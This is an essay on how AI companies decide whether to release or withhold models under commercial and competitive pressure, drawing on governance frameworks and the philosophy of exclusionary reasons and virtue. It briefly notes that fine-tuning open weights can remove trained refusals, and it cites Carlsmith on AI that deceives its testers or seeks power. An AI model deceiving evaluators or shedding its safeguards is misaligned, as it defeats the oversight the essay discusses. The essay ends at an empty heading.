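# Legitimate reasons for releasing or withholding AI systems under commercial and competitive pressure

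## What a release decision is and what presses on it

After training a model, an AI company must decide whether to release it, and if so to whom, when and with what protections. That choice is a release decision, even if the company withholds the model. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese firms, now make such decisions several times a year. They mostly follow policies they wrote themselves, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to add requirements. People disagree about facts, such as how dangerous a model is, and about which reasons for releasing it should count. A company might release a model because it helps people, because it brings in money, because a rival is about to release something similar, or because the launch date is set and nobody wants to move it.

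Suppose a company has a new model ready. The company's rules allow the model's misuse filter, the software that blocks dangerous requests, to let through at most 10 of every 1,000 test attacks, but it lets through 13. The safety team thinks six weeks of work would bring the number within the limit, but can't promise it. A rival will ship a comparable model next month. The sales team has promised the new model to several large customers, who ask about it every week. Nobody at the company believes the model will cause a disaster, but they can't rule it out.

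### The range of options

The company can release a model to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API (an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range with examples. Outsiders could not use Google's Flamingo at all. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5, or train it further for their own purposes. Meta published the weights of Llama 4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published those of R1. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run it.

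Dividing the closed end of the range more finely helps a company make its own decision, because the company may still be heavily using a model that the public cannot access.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the company can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| No use | Nobody, apart from testers | Everything except the lost time |
| Internal deployment | The company's staff and its own software | Access, but not the code, data or research the model has already produced |
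| Selected partners | A few outside organisations | Access, one partner at a time |
| Staged release | A small group, then wider ones | Access, with a chance to stop at each step |
| General access | Any customer, through servers the company controls | Access, at the price of disrupting many customers |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

The biggest change comes in the last row, where users can download the model. As long as the company runs the model itself, it keeps what the governance researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. The developer loses these controls over downloaded copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk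 Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible because users can copy, alter, host and pass on the model where its developer cannot see them.

Publishing a model's weights also makes its protections easier to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically lays a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little further training can bring back what the wrapper hid. Once the weights are public, other people may therefore be able to remove refusals that the company trained into the model. As a remedy, *Deep Ignorance* studies keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In the example above, the weak protection is a filter between users and the model, and anyone running a downloaded copy could leave it out.

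One possible compromise is staged release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual method, in which a developer gives a small, selected group access to a hosted model, watches for problems, and widens the group as confidence grows. If something goes wrong early on, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. Our imagined company could give ten customers access next month and keep repairing the filter. But it would learn only a limited amount from them, because a misuse filter fails against hostile users, and the company would screen those users out when picking its first ten customers. Closing an account also wouldn't remove a dangerous answer that the customer had already received.

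Internal deployment is easy to overlook because, from outside, it looks the same as not using the model at all. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a model that it had no plans to release but that its staff used "heavily" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that companies increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that this internal use still affects the public, because it shapes the systems a company will later sell. So when a company announces that it is withholding a model, one still has to ask how much the company itself relies on it.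 Anthropic made such an announcement about Claude Mythos in April 2026, according to Nolan's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026).

### Who decides, and what reaches them

In most large AI companies, executives decide whether to release a model, with advice from safety specialists. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee's authority covers the whole organisation, including the for-profit arm. The framework's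 details may change, because OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's earlier policies gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports, according to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of that prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the trust elects a majority of the board, while the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters.

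The people at the top of these structures receive several kinds of information at once, and the safety findings are often the least definite. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public account of how the company meets its legal duties, acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold but cannot establish that it has. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out one of its own thresholds, for AI that can do AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The nonprofit evaluator METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its judgment primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.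 Those staff were informed and may well be right, but an impatient executive can dispute a finding of that kind more easily than a measured failure rate.

Deadlines can lead developers to rush safety tests. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic had to repeat its evaluations every three months. It finished one round three days late, then lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff would not rush to draw out a model's full abilities. That deadline came from a safety rule, but commercial deadlines can also cause rushed testing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has told investors new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

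Revenue forecasts are much more exact than safety estimates. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the company has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers whatever its sales are. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) adds that five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. A six-week delay is long for a business like that, and its finance department can estimate the lost revenue as a single figure, while the safety team in the example can give only a range with a caveat.

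News about rivals can change a company's priorities within days. After Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The company paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI cut any safety testing, but it does show how much a company will drop when it feels it is falling behind. Public shareholders could add to the pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might mark Anthropic down as slow if it held back a model while OpenAI shipped. Some companies even provide for competitors' releases in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out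 which dangerous capabilities they test for and what protections each requires.

### Beliefs about the system, and the costs and benefits that count

All this information can change what decision-makers believe about how the system will behave. It can also change which costs and benefits they treat as relevant, given that the system behaves well or badly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew this distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he asked why anyone would deploy an AI system that would go on to seek power in ways its makers never intended.

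Decision-makers' beliefs about a system depend on how much effort they put into testing, how good their tools are, how closely the tests resemble real use, whether the system deceives them, and how clearly they think. Carlsmith lists benefits that might draw them towards deployment, including profit, power, prestige, solving social problems, the momentum of scientific discovery, the need to keep up with a competitor, and the wish to stop someone else from deploying first. The reasons he lists against deployment include an unreliable product's poor sales, legal and reputational damage, danger to the decision-makers and their families, and concern for everyone else. He presents these as considerations that may influence people, without claiming that all of them should.

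He presents this as a toy model and treats the decision-makers as a single mind, which no company is. His question was also narrower than most release decisions. The division carries over well to ordinary misuse, however, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. Let p be the probability that releasing the model now does no serious harm, G the gain if it does none, and L the loss if it does. Then

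value of releasing now = p × G − (1 − p) × L.

Suppose waiting six weeks has no value, and the company in the example has these invented figures: p is 95%, G is 10 and L is 300. Releasing now is worth 9.5 − 15, or −5.5, so the company should wait. Pressure can reverse this decision by changing what people believe. If someone argues that 13 failures instead of 10 is noise and the others at the meeting agree, p rises to 98%, releasing is worth 9.8 − 6, or +3.8, and the company releases. Pressure can also change which losses people count. If p stays at 95% but half of the loss would fall on strangers who will never be customers or plaintiffs, and the people at the meeting leave them out, L drops to 150, releasing is worth 9.5 − 7.5, or +2, and the company again releases. Someone who saw only the outcome could not tell which of the two had happened.

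Better tests or an independent evaluator can correct a belief distorted by the desire to ship, but they don't help when a company understands the danger and disregards other people's losses. Carlsmith compares this second failure to carbon emissions, in that each actor may behave rationally by its own standards while the combined effect is very bad for everyone.

He defines deployment as the point at which a system moves from testing to real-world influence, and he allows that this can happen gradually. This definition is relevant to the options above because a model that writes much of its developer's code has arguably passed that point, whatever the company has announced.

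### Motive, justification and what outsiders can check

A company that releases a model normally explains why, but the explanation may not match what motivated it. Philosophers commonly distinguish the reasons that favour an action from the reasons that motivate someone to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with a tax on sugary drinks. The reason in favour of the tax may be that it will reduce child obesity, and the tax can be good policy even if the government adopts it because some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

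A motive is the consideration that actually moves a decision-maker. A justification is a consideration that makes the decision right, or that someone offers to show that it is. People can sincerely offer a justification that fails, and a decision made from a bad motive can still be justified. Suppose the company in the example waits six weeks because the board is worried about a shortage of chips to run the model on, but announces that safety comes first. Waiting is still right if the filter needed the work.

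One can therefore ask three separate questions about any release decision.

Philosophers disagree about whether the rightness of an act depends only on the facts or also on what the agent could know. The encyclopedia's example is a host who serves guests a cake without knowing that someone has poisoned it. The host acted wrongly but blamelessly if only the facts matter, and was justified if what the host could know matters too. A company that releases a model after honest testing and then sees it do harm is in a similar position, except that the company chooses how thoroughly to test. On either view, not knowing about the danger is a poor defence if another month of tests could have revealed it.

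The reasons behind a release decision matter even when the decision was right, because they help predict the next one. A company that delayed a release because it lacked chips will not delay once it has them. A company's motives are harder to identify than a person's, since directors who voted the same way may have had different reasons.

**Can outsiders check the reasons?** *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that established risk-management standards call for organisations to record their risk assessments, and that some AI rules now call for developers to explain why they went ahead with a deployment. It adds that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment. OpenAI commits to documenting why it finds a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An outsider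 with access to such a record can test the justification, but the record gives only indirect evidence of the motive, because the people who write it know what a good reason looks like.

Four kinds of reason recur in these decisions, and the example contains all four. Safety reasons concern the harm a model could do or help someone do, here through a filter that misses too many attacks. Commercial reasons concern revenue, investment and the company's value, here the customers who want to start paying. Competitive reasons concern what rivals have done or will do, here next month's launch. Reasons of convenience concern the trouble a choice saves or causes inside the company, such as moving a promised date and rerunning the tests. Carlsmith's scheme puts whatever people treat as relevant on one scale. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some reasons work differently. He described exclusionary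 reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, however strong those are.

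## Reasons that are outweighed and reasons that are barred

If a company weighs revenue against harm, a large enough sum of money can justify almost any release. An exclusionary reason would prevent this by keeping revenue out of a particular decision, however much the company stood to earn. Philosophers disagree about whether reasons can work this way or whether exclusion is just a form of weighing.

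### Three ways a reason can fail to settle a choice

Someone who gets up early to catch a train has a reason to stay in bed, but the reason to catch the train outweighs it. The reason to stay in bed still has force, and the person would act on it if the train left an hour later. Most everyday decisions seem to work like this. Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, defends the general principle that you ought to do something if and only if your reasons for it, taken together, outweigh your reasons for any alternative.

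The fact that an act would deceive someone is normally a reason against it, but it is no reason against bluffing in poker, because the players have agreed to a game in which they mislead each other. A player who bluffs therefore isn't committing a small wrong that the pleasure of the game outweighs. Philosophers say that the circumstances have disabled, cancelled or undercut the reason against deception.

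In American criminal courts, if the police obtain a confession by violating a suspect's rights, the court keeps it from the jury or tells the jurors to ignore it, even if it is true. Adams takes this rule as the model for exclusion in *In defense of exclusionary reasons* (2021). A true confession is good evidence, unlike a fake one, which would be worthless even without a special rule. The court still doesn't let the true confession count towards a guilty verdict, though it may count elsewhere, for instance in a civil case.

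Adams also gives an everyday example, in which Kelly is deciding whether to eat a hamburger. If something rotten has got into the burger, it is no longer tasty, so Kelly no longer has that reason to eat it. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is as tasty as before, but its taste doesn't count towards Kelly's choice, and making it tastier would change nothing. Kelly may regret missing it, and a friend at the same table may eat it because it is tasty. The exclusion covers hot dogs too, since it comes from the kind of choice Kelly is making. But if Kelly were starving and had to eat meat, taste could count again in choosing which meat.

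The company with the leaky misuse filter could hold its model back in any of these ways. If its large customers cancel their orders, the commercial reason for releasing next month is gone. If they don't cancel, the expected harm may still outweigh the revenue and everything else in favour of release. And if the company has ruled that sales don't count in deciding whether a filter is good enough, the revenue still matters for financial planning but is excluded from that decision. An outsider sees a delay in all three cases. But if the customers offered to pay ten times as much, the revenue could outweigh the harm in the second case, while in the third it would still be excluded.

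### Colin's promise

Raz introduced exclusionary reasons in his 1975 book *Practical Reason and Norms*. In one of his examples, a father called Colin has promised his wife that in all decisions about their son's education he will act only for the son's interests. Colin is now considering a fee-charging private school. If he pays the fees, he can't give up his job to write the book he badly wants to write. He is also prominent in his community, so other parents will follow his lead, including some who can hardly afford the fees. These are real reasons against the school, and the promise doesn't weaken them, but it gives Colin a reason not to act on them.

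Kiesewetter explains why this is a problem for weighing. Suppose Colin's reasons together favour the free state school, but only because of the book. Without the book, his remaining reasons favour the private school. On the usual reading of Raz, Colin ought to choose the private school, even though his reasons as a whole favour the state school. Some conflict remains, as Raz thought it should. Adams illustrates this with a judge who regrets having to impose a minimum sentence because there were good reasons for leniency that the law didn't allow the judge to act on.

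### A worked example

Suppose a company could measure everything that matters about a release in the same units, taking "hold the model" as zero. The public benefit is 40, the expected harm is 70 and the revenue is 50. These figures are invented. If everything counts,

40 + 50 − 70 = +20,

and the company releases. If revenue doesn't count,

40 − 70 = −30,

and it holds. Revenue tips the balance here, as the book does for Colin.

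The company could also reach "hold" by giving revenue less weight. If it counts only a fraction w of revenue, the release is worth 40 + 50w − 70, or 50w − 30. This is negative when w is below 0.6, so the company would hold the model, and an executive might reasonably ask why anyone would want a stricter rule.

But if a new contract raises the revenue to 500, the release is worth 40 + 250 − 70, or +220, at half weight, although the model is just as dangerous. To keep withholding it, the company would have to weight revenue at less than 6%, or less than 0.6% if revenue rose to 5,000.

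| Revenue | Counted in full | Counted at half | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +20, release | −5, hold | −30, hold |
| 500 | +470, release | +220, release | −30, hold |

A cap on revenue would work better than a discount. If at most 25 units of revenue count, the company withholds this model however much it would earn. But if the expected harm is 60 instead of 70, the total under the same cap is 40 + 25 − 60, or +5, and the company releases a model that leaves the public 20 units worse off.

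The arithmetic shows how the rules differ, but not which is right. The argument that revenue of 500 justifies 30 units of net harm, because the company could compensate everyone it hurt and still be far ahead, would be stronger if the company actually paid the compensation. The revenue and public benefit columns also overlap, since customers pay for a model because it helps them. A company that has excluded revenue will therefore be tempted to count some of it again as benefit.

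### A rule in two stages

A company that ignored money in all its release decisions would soon be unable to fund new models. This suggests that a company should ignore revenue only when deciding which options are safe enough. When it chooses among those options, revenue counts like any other consideration.

Suppose that an option is safe enough if its public benefit at least equals its expected harm, and that the company has these choices:

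| Option | Benefit | Harm | Revenue | Benefit minus harm | Total with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 40 | 70 | 50 | −30 | +20 |
| Release to ten customers now | 12 | 10 | 15 | +2 | +17 |
| Release to everyone in six weeks | 35 | 30 | 5 | +5 | +10 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company simply weighs all the reasons together, it picks the full release now, which has the highest total. Under the two-stage rule that option fails, so the company picks the release to ten customers, which has the highest total of the three options that pass. Waiting six weeks would be slightly better for the public than the release to ten customers, but both are safe enough, so the company may let revenue decide. Business reasons therefore still count for a good deal under the rule. OpenAI's corporate charter has a similar rule for its directors' decisions about safety.

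The rule removes revenue from the sum but doesn't protect the other figures from commercial pressure. If a manager with a sales target persuades the safety team that the expected harm is 38, the full release passes with +2, even though nobody has openly counted revenue. In Carlsmith's terms, the rule governs which costs and benefits count, but the pressure here affects what people believe. The company can reduce this risk by keeping sales forecasts away from the people who estimate the harm, but that precaution is separate from the rule.

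### Policies, roles and organisations

Raz thought that an exclusionary reason is a reason not to be motivated by certain considerations. Adams thinks this is a mistake. If I promise to collect you from the airport, I have promised to turn up, and the promise isn't about why I do it. People may sometimes need to manage their motives, but only because they have already worked out what they ought to do and worry that they won't do it. We also can't choose which of our reasons to act for in the way we choose what to do.

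Adams bases exclusion on justification instead. One fact can count against another fact's counting towards a choice. If the first fact is about the second, it disables the second, as news of the cancelled orders disables the revenue. If the first fact is about the kind of choice someone is making, it excludes the second. A company's commitment to judge safety on safety grounds alone excludes revenue, because it concerns the kind of decision the company is making rather than how much money a release would bring in.

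Adams's version suits companies better than Raz's. A board can't stop its directors from wanting their shares to rise, and outsiders couldn't verify it if it did. But it can require a case for release that holds up without counting revenue. A director who wants the launch but votes on the test results satisfies Adams's version.

Adams argues that people should have the power to exclude good reasons from some decisions because morality leaves many things open, and people have to settle them somehow. For example, morality doesn't determine which side of the road a country should drive on, but once public policy has settled on the left, the reasons for choosing the right no longer count when a driver pulls out of a side street. Social roles also exclude reasons. A teacher can't raise a student's grade even slightly out of fondness, however strong, and good financial advice doesn't depend on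 what the adviser stands to earn. Organisations also have to specialise, and a school, church or business can last only if its rules settle which goods it pursues and which it leaves to others.

The financial adviser's case is close to the AI company's, but the general argument shows only that a company could exclude revenue from consideration, not that it should. A business might equally organise itself so that nobody in the sales department has to think about strangers' safety. Adams would say that morality limits such arrangements, just as it condemns a murder law with exceptions for race, but a great many arrangements fall within those limits.

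Whether revenue counts as a reason also depends on how people describe the choice. It is irrelevant if executives ask whether the model is safe enough, but relevant if they ask whether to launch this quarter, even though the model and the test results are the same. Adams accepts that choosing the right description takes judgement, and compares evasive descriptions to a child's claim that it wasn't hitting anyone, only moving its arms. In a company, the person who writes the meeting agenda may therefore decide in advance whether revenue counts.

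### Could weighing do the same work?

Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, accepts that exclusion is a coherent idea but argues that nobody ever needs it. In one of Raz's examples, Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment, and refuses because she is too tired to judge it. Raz took her tiredness as a reason not to act on the merits of the offer. Himma points out that considering an offer is itself an act, and that Ann has ordinary reasons not to do it when exhausted. In another example, a commanding officer orders Jeremy, a soldier, to take a tradesman's van. Himma thinks the order is simply a very weighty reason, outweighed only in exceptional cases such as gross injustice. He also treats Colin's promise, in a third example, as a strong reason that only a catastrophe would outweigh.

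Himma also argues that torturing a person for ten seconds would be wrong even if someone guaranteed you a trillion dollars for it, because the damage to human dignity and autonomy vastly outweighs anything the money could do for you. On this view, the company in the example needed a much higher figure than 70 for the harm, but it could still have counted its revenue.

This works less well for releases than for torture, because a release usually brings only a chance of serious harm. Suppose no sum of money can outweigh the harm itself. If even a one-in-a-million chance of that harm also outweighs every sum, nobody could sell a car. If a small chance has only limited weight, a large enough contract will outweigh it, and the company will release the system. The two-stage rule avoids both results by judging the risk against a standard that leaves revenue out. Himma could fairly reply that setting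 the standard required some weighing, but nobody has to repeat it each time a customer raises its offer.

Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, makes a deeper objection. He thinks most people do believe that promises and moral duties stop some reasons from counting, but that they are wrong. In his view, a valid reason always counts, and only seems not to when something much heavier outweighs it. He illustrates this with an image that Raz himself suggested to him. Someone standing below a dam sees no water until it spills over the top, but all the water behind the dam has been raising the level. In the same way, good consequences count in favour of breaking a moral rule long before there are enough of them to justify it. It takes less to justify stealing than killing, but Moore thinks even the rule against torturing an innocent child would give way if all of humanity would otherwise die.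 He argues that the consequences couldn't have this effect if they had really been excluded.

I find that hard to resist where lives are at stake on both sides.

This argument is less convincing when applied to money. The disaster Moore describes is the death of everyone, and a company that increases its revenue from 50 to 500 isn't averting a disaster. Someone could accept his thresholds and still doubt that a company's earnings should ever be enough to reach them.

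Moore does allow exclusion in a more modest sense, as a reason to stop deliberating. If an earlier decision probably reflected the reasons better than a new one would, it is rational not to reopen it. This applies well to a company that set its limit of 10 successful attacks per 1,000 before it had a launch date and has now measured 13. The limit could still be wrong, and new evidence about misuse would be a good reason to revisit it, but a customer's impatience is not evidence about misuse.

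Raz had a further argument, about arbitration, which Moore also discusses. An arbitrator's ruling already takes account of the reasons on both sides, so the parties would count those reasons twice if they weighed them again alongside the ruling. A safety limit can work the same way. If the company chose a limit of 10 instead of 5 partly because a stricter limit would cause expensive delays, anyone who cites the cost of delay at 13 is counting it a second time.

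### What excluding a reason is for

Even if careful weighing would always reach the right answer, other people may need to know the answer in advance. Heuer, in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusion must serve some value, and that this value also determines which reasons are excluded. One such value is predictability. People's actions are easier to predict if certain reasons are excluded, especially private ones. An outsider who knows the company's limit and its test result can predict that it will wait. If revenue also counted, the outsider would need the sales forecast too.

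A promise also protects the person who receives it. Heuer says that the promisee's interest takes priority over the promisor's own interests and inclinations, rather than merely competing with them. This is why it matters whom Colin promised. Himma retells the story as if Colin had promised himself, but in Raz's version he promised his wife, who can complain if he breaks the promise. Moore thinks that a promise to oneself is at most a sign of resolve. A safety limit in a private memo is rather like a promise to oneself. If the company publishes the limit and invites customers and governments to rely on it, the limit is closer to Colin's promise to his wife.

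Heuer defends a version of Raz's view and doubts accounts like Adams's. She objects that an obligation can't make something valuable stop being valuable. A parent who has promised to consider only the child's interests, and so chooses a distant and expensive school, still has to pay the fees and organise the long commute. Adams can agree, because excluding a reason from one choice doesn't cancel it. The cost of a delayed launch still matters, and the company may respond to it by adding engineers to the repair or renegotiating with its customers.

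One of Heuer's own examples is a problem for an account based only on motives. Sophie, a doctor, has to carry out several tests before an operation and forgets one. She has failed in her duty, but she didn't act for an excluded reason, because forgetting isn't acting for a reason. Heuer therefore adds that people ought to do what the reasons that aren't excluded support, and she derives this from how a well-informed person would deliberate. Similarly, an AI company's staff could be indifferent to revenue and still release a dangerous model because somebody forgot to run a test.

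### When the excluded reason is a moral one

Suppose the new model helps doctors choose treatments, and some patients will go without the right treatment while the company repairs its filter. Their need is a moral reason for releasing the model, and a rule that excluded it would be much harder to defend than one that excluded revenue. Raz's example contains a mild form of this problem, since Colin's promise rules out concern for the parents who can't afford to follow his lead as well as for his book.

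Jordan (2018), in *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority*, argues that excluding moral reasons conflicts with an attractive picture of moral motivation, on which good people care about what matters morally. If the patients' need is still a real reason but a good person must not act on it, that person will be divided even when acting well. A disabled reason has no force left, so it causes no such division. Jordan also thinks that legal decisions do not require exclusion, since outweighing and disabling can explain them. John McDowell's idea of silencing, on which some considerations cease to be reasons for a virtuous person in a given situation, would also avoid the conflict.

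Jordan's objection does little to support revenue as a reason. Few people would think worse of a safety reviewer for being indifferent to the sales figures, though they might well if the reviewer didn't care about the patients.

The two-stage rule above counts the patients as part of the public benefit. If treating them sooner adds 45 units, the full release has a benefit of 85 against a harm of 70, so it passes by 15 without counting revenue. A stricter first stage might ignore benefits and set a ceiling on harm, say 50, in which case the same release would fail however many patients it helped. Heuer's account supports counting the patients, because excluding revenue is meant to protect the public from the company's own interests, and the patients are part of the public. The case for the ceiling is that a company eager to launch can almost always find some patients who would benefit, and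 estimates of how much a model will help them are easy to inflate.

Adams suggests what a company might do if it adopts a ceiling. A driver sees an injured animal beside a motorway where the law forbids stopping. The animal's suffering isn't a legal ground for pulling over, but it is a reason to look for a safe way to leave the road and come back, to phone animal control, or to campaign for an exception to the law. Likewise, the company could offer the model only to hospitals, where it knows the users and can watch for misuse, while it repairs the filter for everyone else. If the patients were the reason for a full release, hospital access should largely satisfy it, so an executive who still wants to launch to the general public next month has some other reason.

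Sometimes only a full release would reach the patients in time. Adams allows that an excluded reason can then prevail, and compares the case to a soldier's. Soldiers normally obey orders without weighing the risk to civilians, but a soldier must refuse an order to commit an atrocity. The reason for refusing has to be stronger than the reasons for acting as a soldier on that occasion, though it needn't be stronger than the reasons for having an army. For the company, this means weighing the patients' need against the value of following its safety rule this time, including the trust of people who relied on the rule. A company that makes this exception should be able to show why restricted access wouldn't have been enough, and its justification should hold even if the release earned nothing.

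## What a person or company of good character would weigh

A rule against considering revenue applies no matter who is deciding. Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, starts with the character of the person deciding. On this view, a company makes good release decisions by having directors who can tell what matters in each case without a list of permitted reasons.

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) compares virtue to perception. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and needs no further reason to act. Someone who helped only because it would also look good wouldn't be showing kindness. A kind person doesn't need a theory of kindness, or even the word, as long as they see helping as the thing to do.

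### Silencing and self-control

McDowell thinks that when courage requires risking their lives, courageous people don't see the danger as any reason to leave, even though they care about staying alive. He calls this silencing, because the danger stops being a reason for them rather than being outweighed by their duty.

McDowell reaches this view from Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. Self-controlled people do the right thing, but they have to overcome a wish to do something else. He argues that if courageous people weighed the danger as a reason to run, we might as well picture them feeling an urge to run, as strong as the weight they gave the danger, and then overcoming it, so they would only be self-controlled.

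Aristotle also described weak-willed people, who know what they should do and don't do it, and vicious people, who sincerely believe in the wrong ends. All four types could sit on the board of the company whose filter lets through 13 test attacks when the limit is 10. The virtuous director sees that the filter doesn't work well enough yet and that strangers would suffer if the company launched, and doesn't see the waiting customers as any reason to launch. The self-controlled director keeps thinking about the customers but votes to wait. The weak-willed director agrees that the company should wait but votes to launch. McDowell, following Aristotle, would say that the desire to launch has clouded this director's view of the risk. The vicious director believes the company exists to make revenue and votes to launch with a clear conscience.

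The director who wanted the launch but voted on the test results, and so satisfied Adams's account of exclusion, is the self-controlled one. Such a director is divided even when voting well. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* criticises this division when the excluded reasons are moral ones.

Silencing can sound like indifference to money, and *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug, 2022) notes that some virtue ethicists reject the idea. It can mean that virtuous people feel no temptation to do the wrong thing, or that they believe they have no reason at all to do it. The claim about temptation is easier to accept. A wise director knows that people may lose their jobs if the company loses its biggest customer by waiting. But the director can regret that loss, and work hard to make up for it in some other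 way, without being tempted to ship a bad filter.

The virtuous and the self-controlled director cast the same vote, but the difference between them could matter if six weeks turned into twelve. The self-controlled director has to resist temptation again at every meeting, while customers leave and the rival's sales grow. But people who feel a temptation know it is there, so they may ask to keep the sales forecast out of the safety meeting, a precaution that might never occur to someone who wasn't tempted. A company that has to fill a whole board can more realistically look for self-control than for virtue.

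Silencing also doesn't settle whether 13 is too many. The customers' orders stop counting as a reason only for a director who has already seen that the company must wait. A director who honestly thinks 13 is close enough to 10 will see no reason to ignore them. McDowell accepts that no set of rules could settle such questions in advance, because even carefully written rules would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Suppose one filter lets through only 9 attacks, but one of them produces instructions for making a pathogen, while another lets through 13 that produce nothing worse than insults. A good director would hold back the first model despite its passing score and might release the second. But a worse director could use the same freedom to explain away any result.

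McDowell also thinks that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. A kind person must be able to recognise claims of fairness too, because sometimes an action will upset one person but what matters is somebody else's right. In the example, the sales staff made their promises in good faith and will be embarrassed if the launch slips. A director with plenty of sympathy but little sense of fairness might launch to spare them that embarrassment, even though doing so would be unfair to people outside the company.

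### Honest testing and the money that pays for it

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) explains why good people may find it hard to stay good inside an organisation. It uses the term "practice" for a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as farming, chess or scientific research. Each practice has internal goods, such as the satisfaction of a fine game or a real discovery, which people can get only by doing the activity well. Money, status and power are external goods, because people can get them in many other ways.

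*Practices, governance, and politics* describes a hypothetical world in which every chess grandmaster plays only for money and prestige. They would have no reason not to cheat, and no reason to stay in chess if something else paid better.

In an AI company, engineering and safety testing look like practices. Their internal goods include a filter that stops attacks, skill at finding the attacks that still get through, and accurate knowledge of how a model behaves. If the testers quietly dropped the hardest attacks from the test set and reported 9 failures instead of 13, they might earn a bonus for an on-time launch, but they would gain none of these internal goods.

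MacIntyre insists that external goods such as money and status really are goods, and that practices need institutions to survive. Testers need salaries and expensive computers, and a company has to earn the money for them. But institutions also compete for money and reward people with money and status, so the practices they support are always at risk of corruption. MacIntyre thought practices could not resist it without justice, courage and truthfulness. He also warned that where external goods came to dominate, the virtues might decline while imitations of them became common.

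This could happen in a testing team without anyone lying. Managers promote the people whose models ship on time. Testers who find a problem in the last week before launch get a reputation for being difficult, and new recruits learn from this what counts as good work. After a few years the team may still publish long reports but have stopped looking for problems that would delay a launch.

The business ethicist Geoff Moore applies MacIntyre's account to companies in *Corporate character*. He argues that a virtuous company pursues profit and reputation only as far as it must to sustain and develop the practice at its core. MacIntyre himself was much more pessimistic, and thought that modern capitalist companies had mostly put external goods like these ahead of their practices. Beadle (2008), in *Why Business Cannot Be a Practice*, objects that business isn't a practice, though businesses do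 house practices. The point about AI companies holds either way, because it requires only that testing and engineering be practices.

Geoff Moore answers the pessimists by arguing that a company that completely destroyed its practice would destroy itself from within. This is less reassuring for AI than for an industry like fishing. An AI company has at least two practices, making models capable and making them safe, and customers notice the quality of the first much sooner. A company could let its safety testing become superficial and still sell excellent models for years. Moore's limit on profit is also hard to apply to a company with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's, because its managers could call almost any amount of revenue necessary.

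### Hagendorff's six virtues and what defeats them

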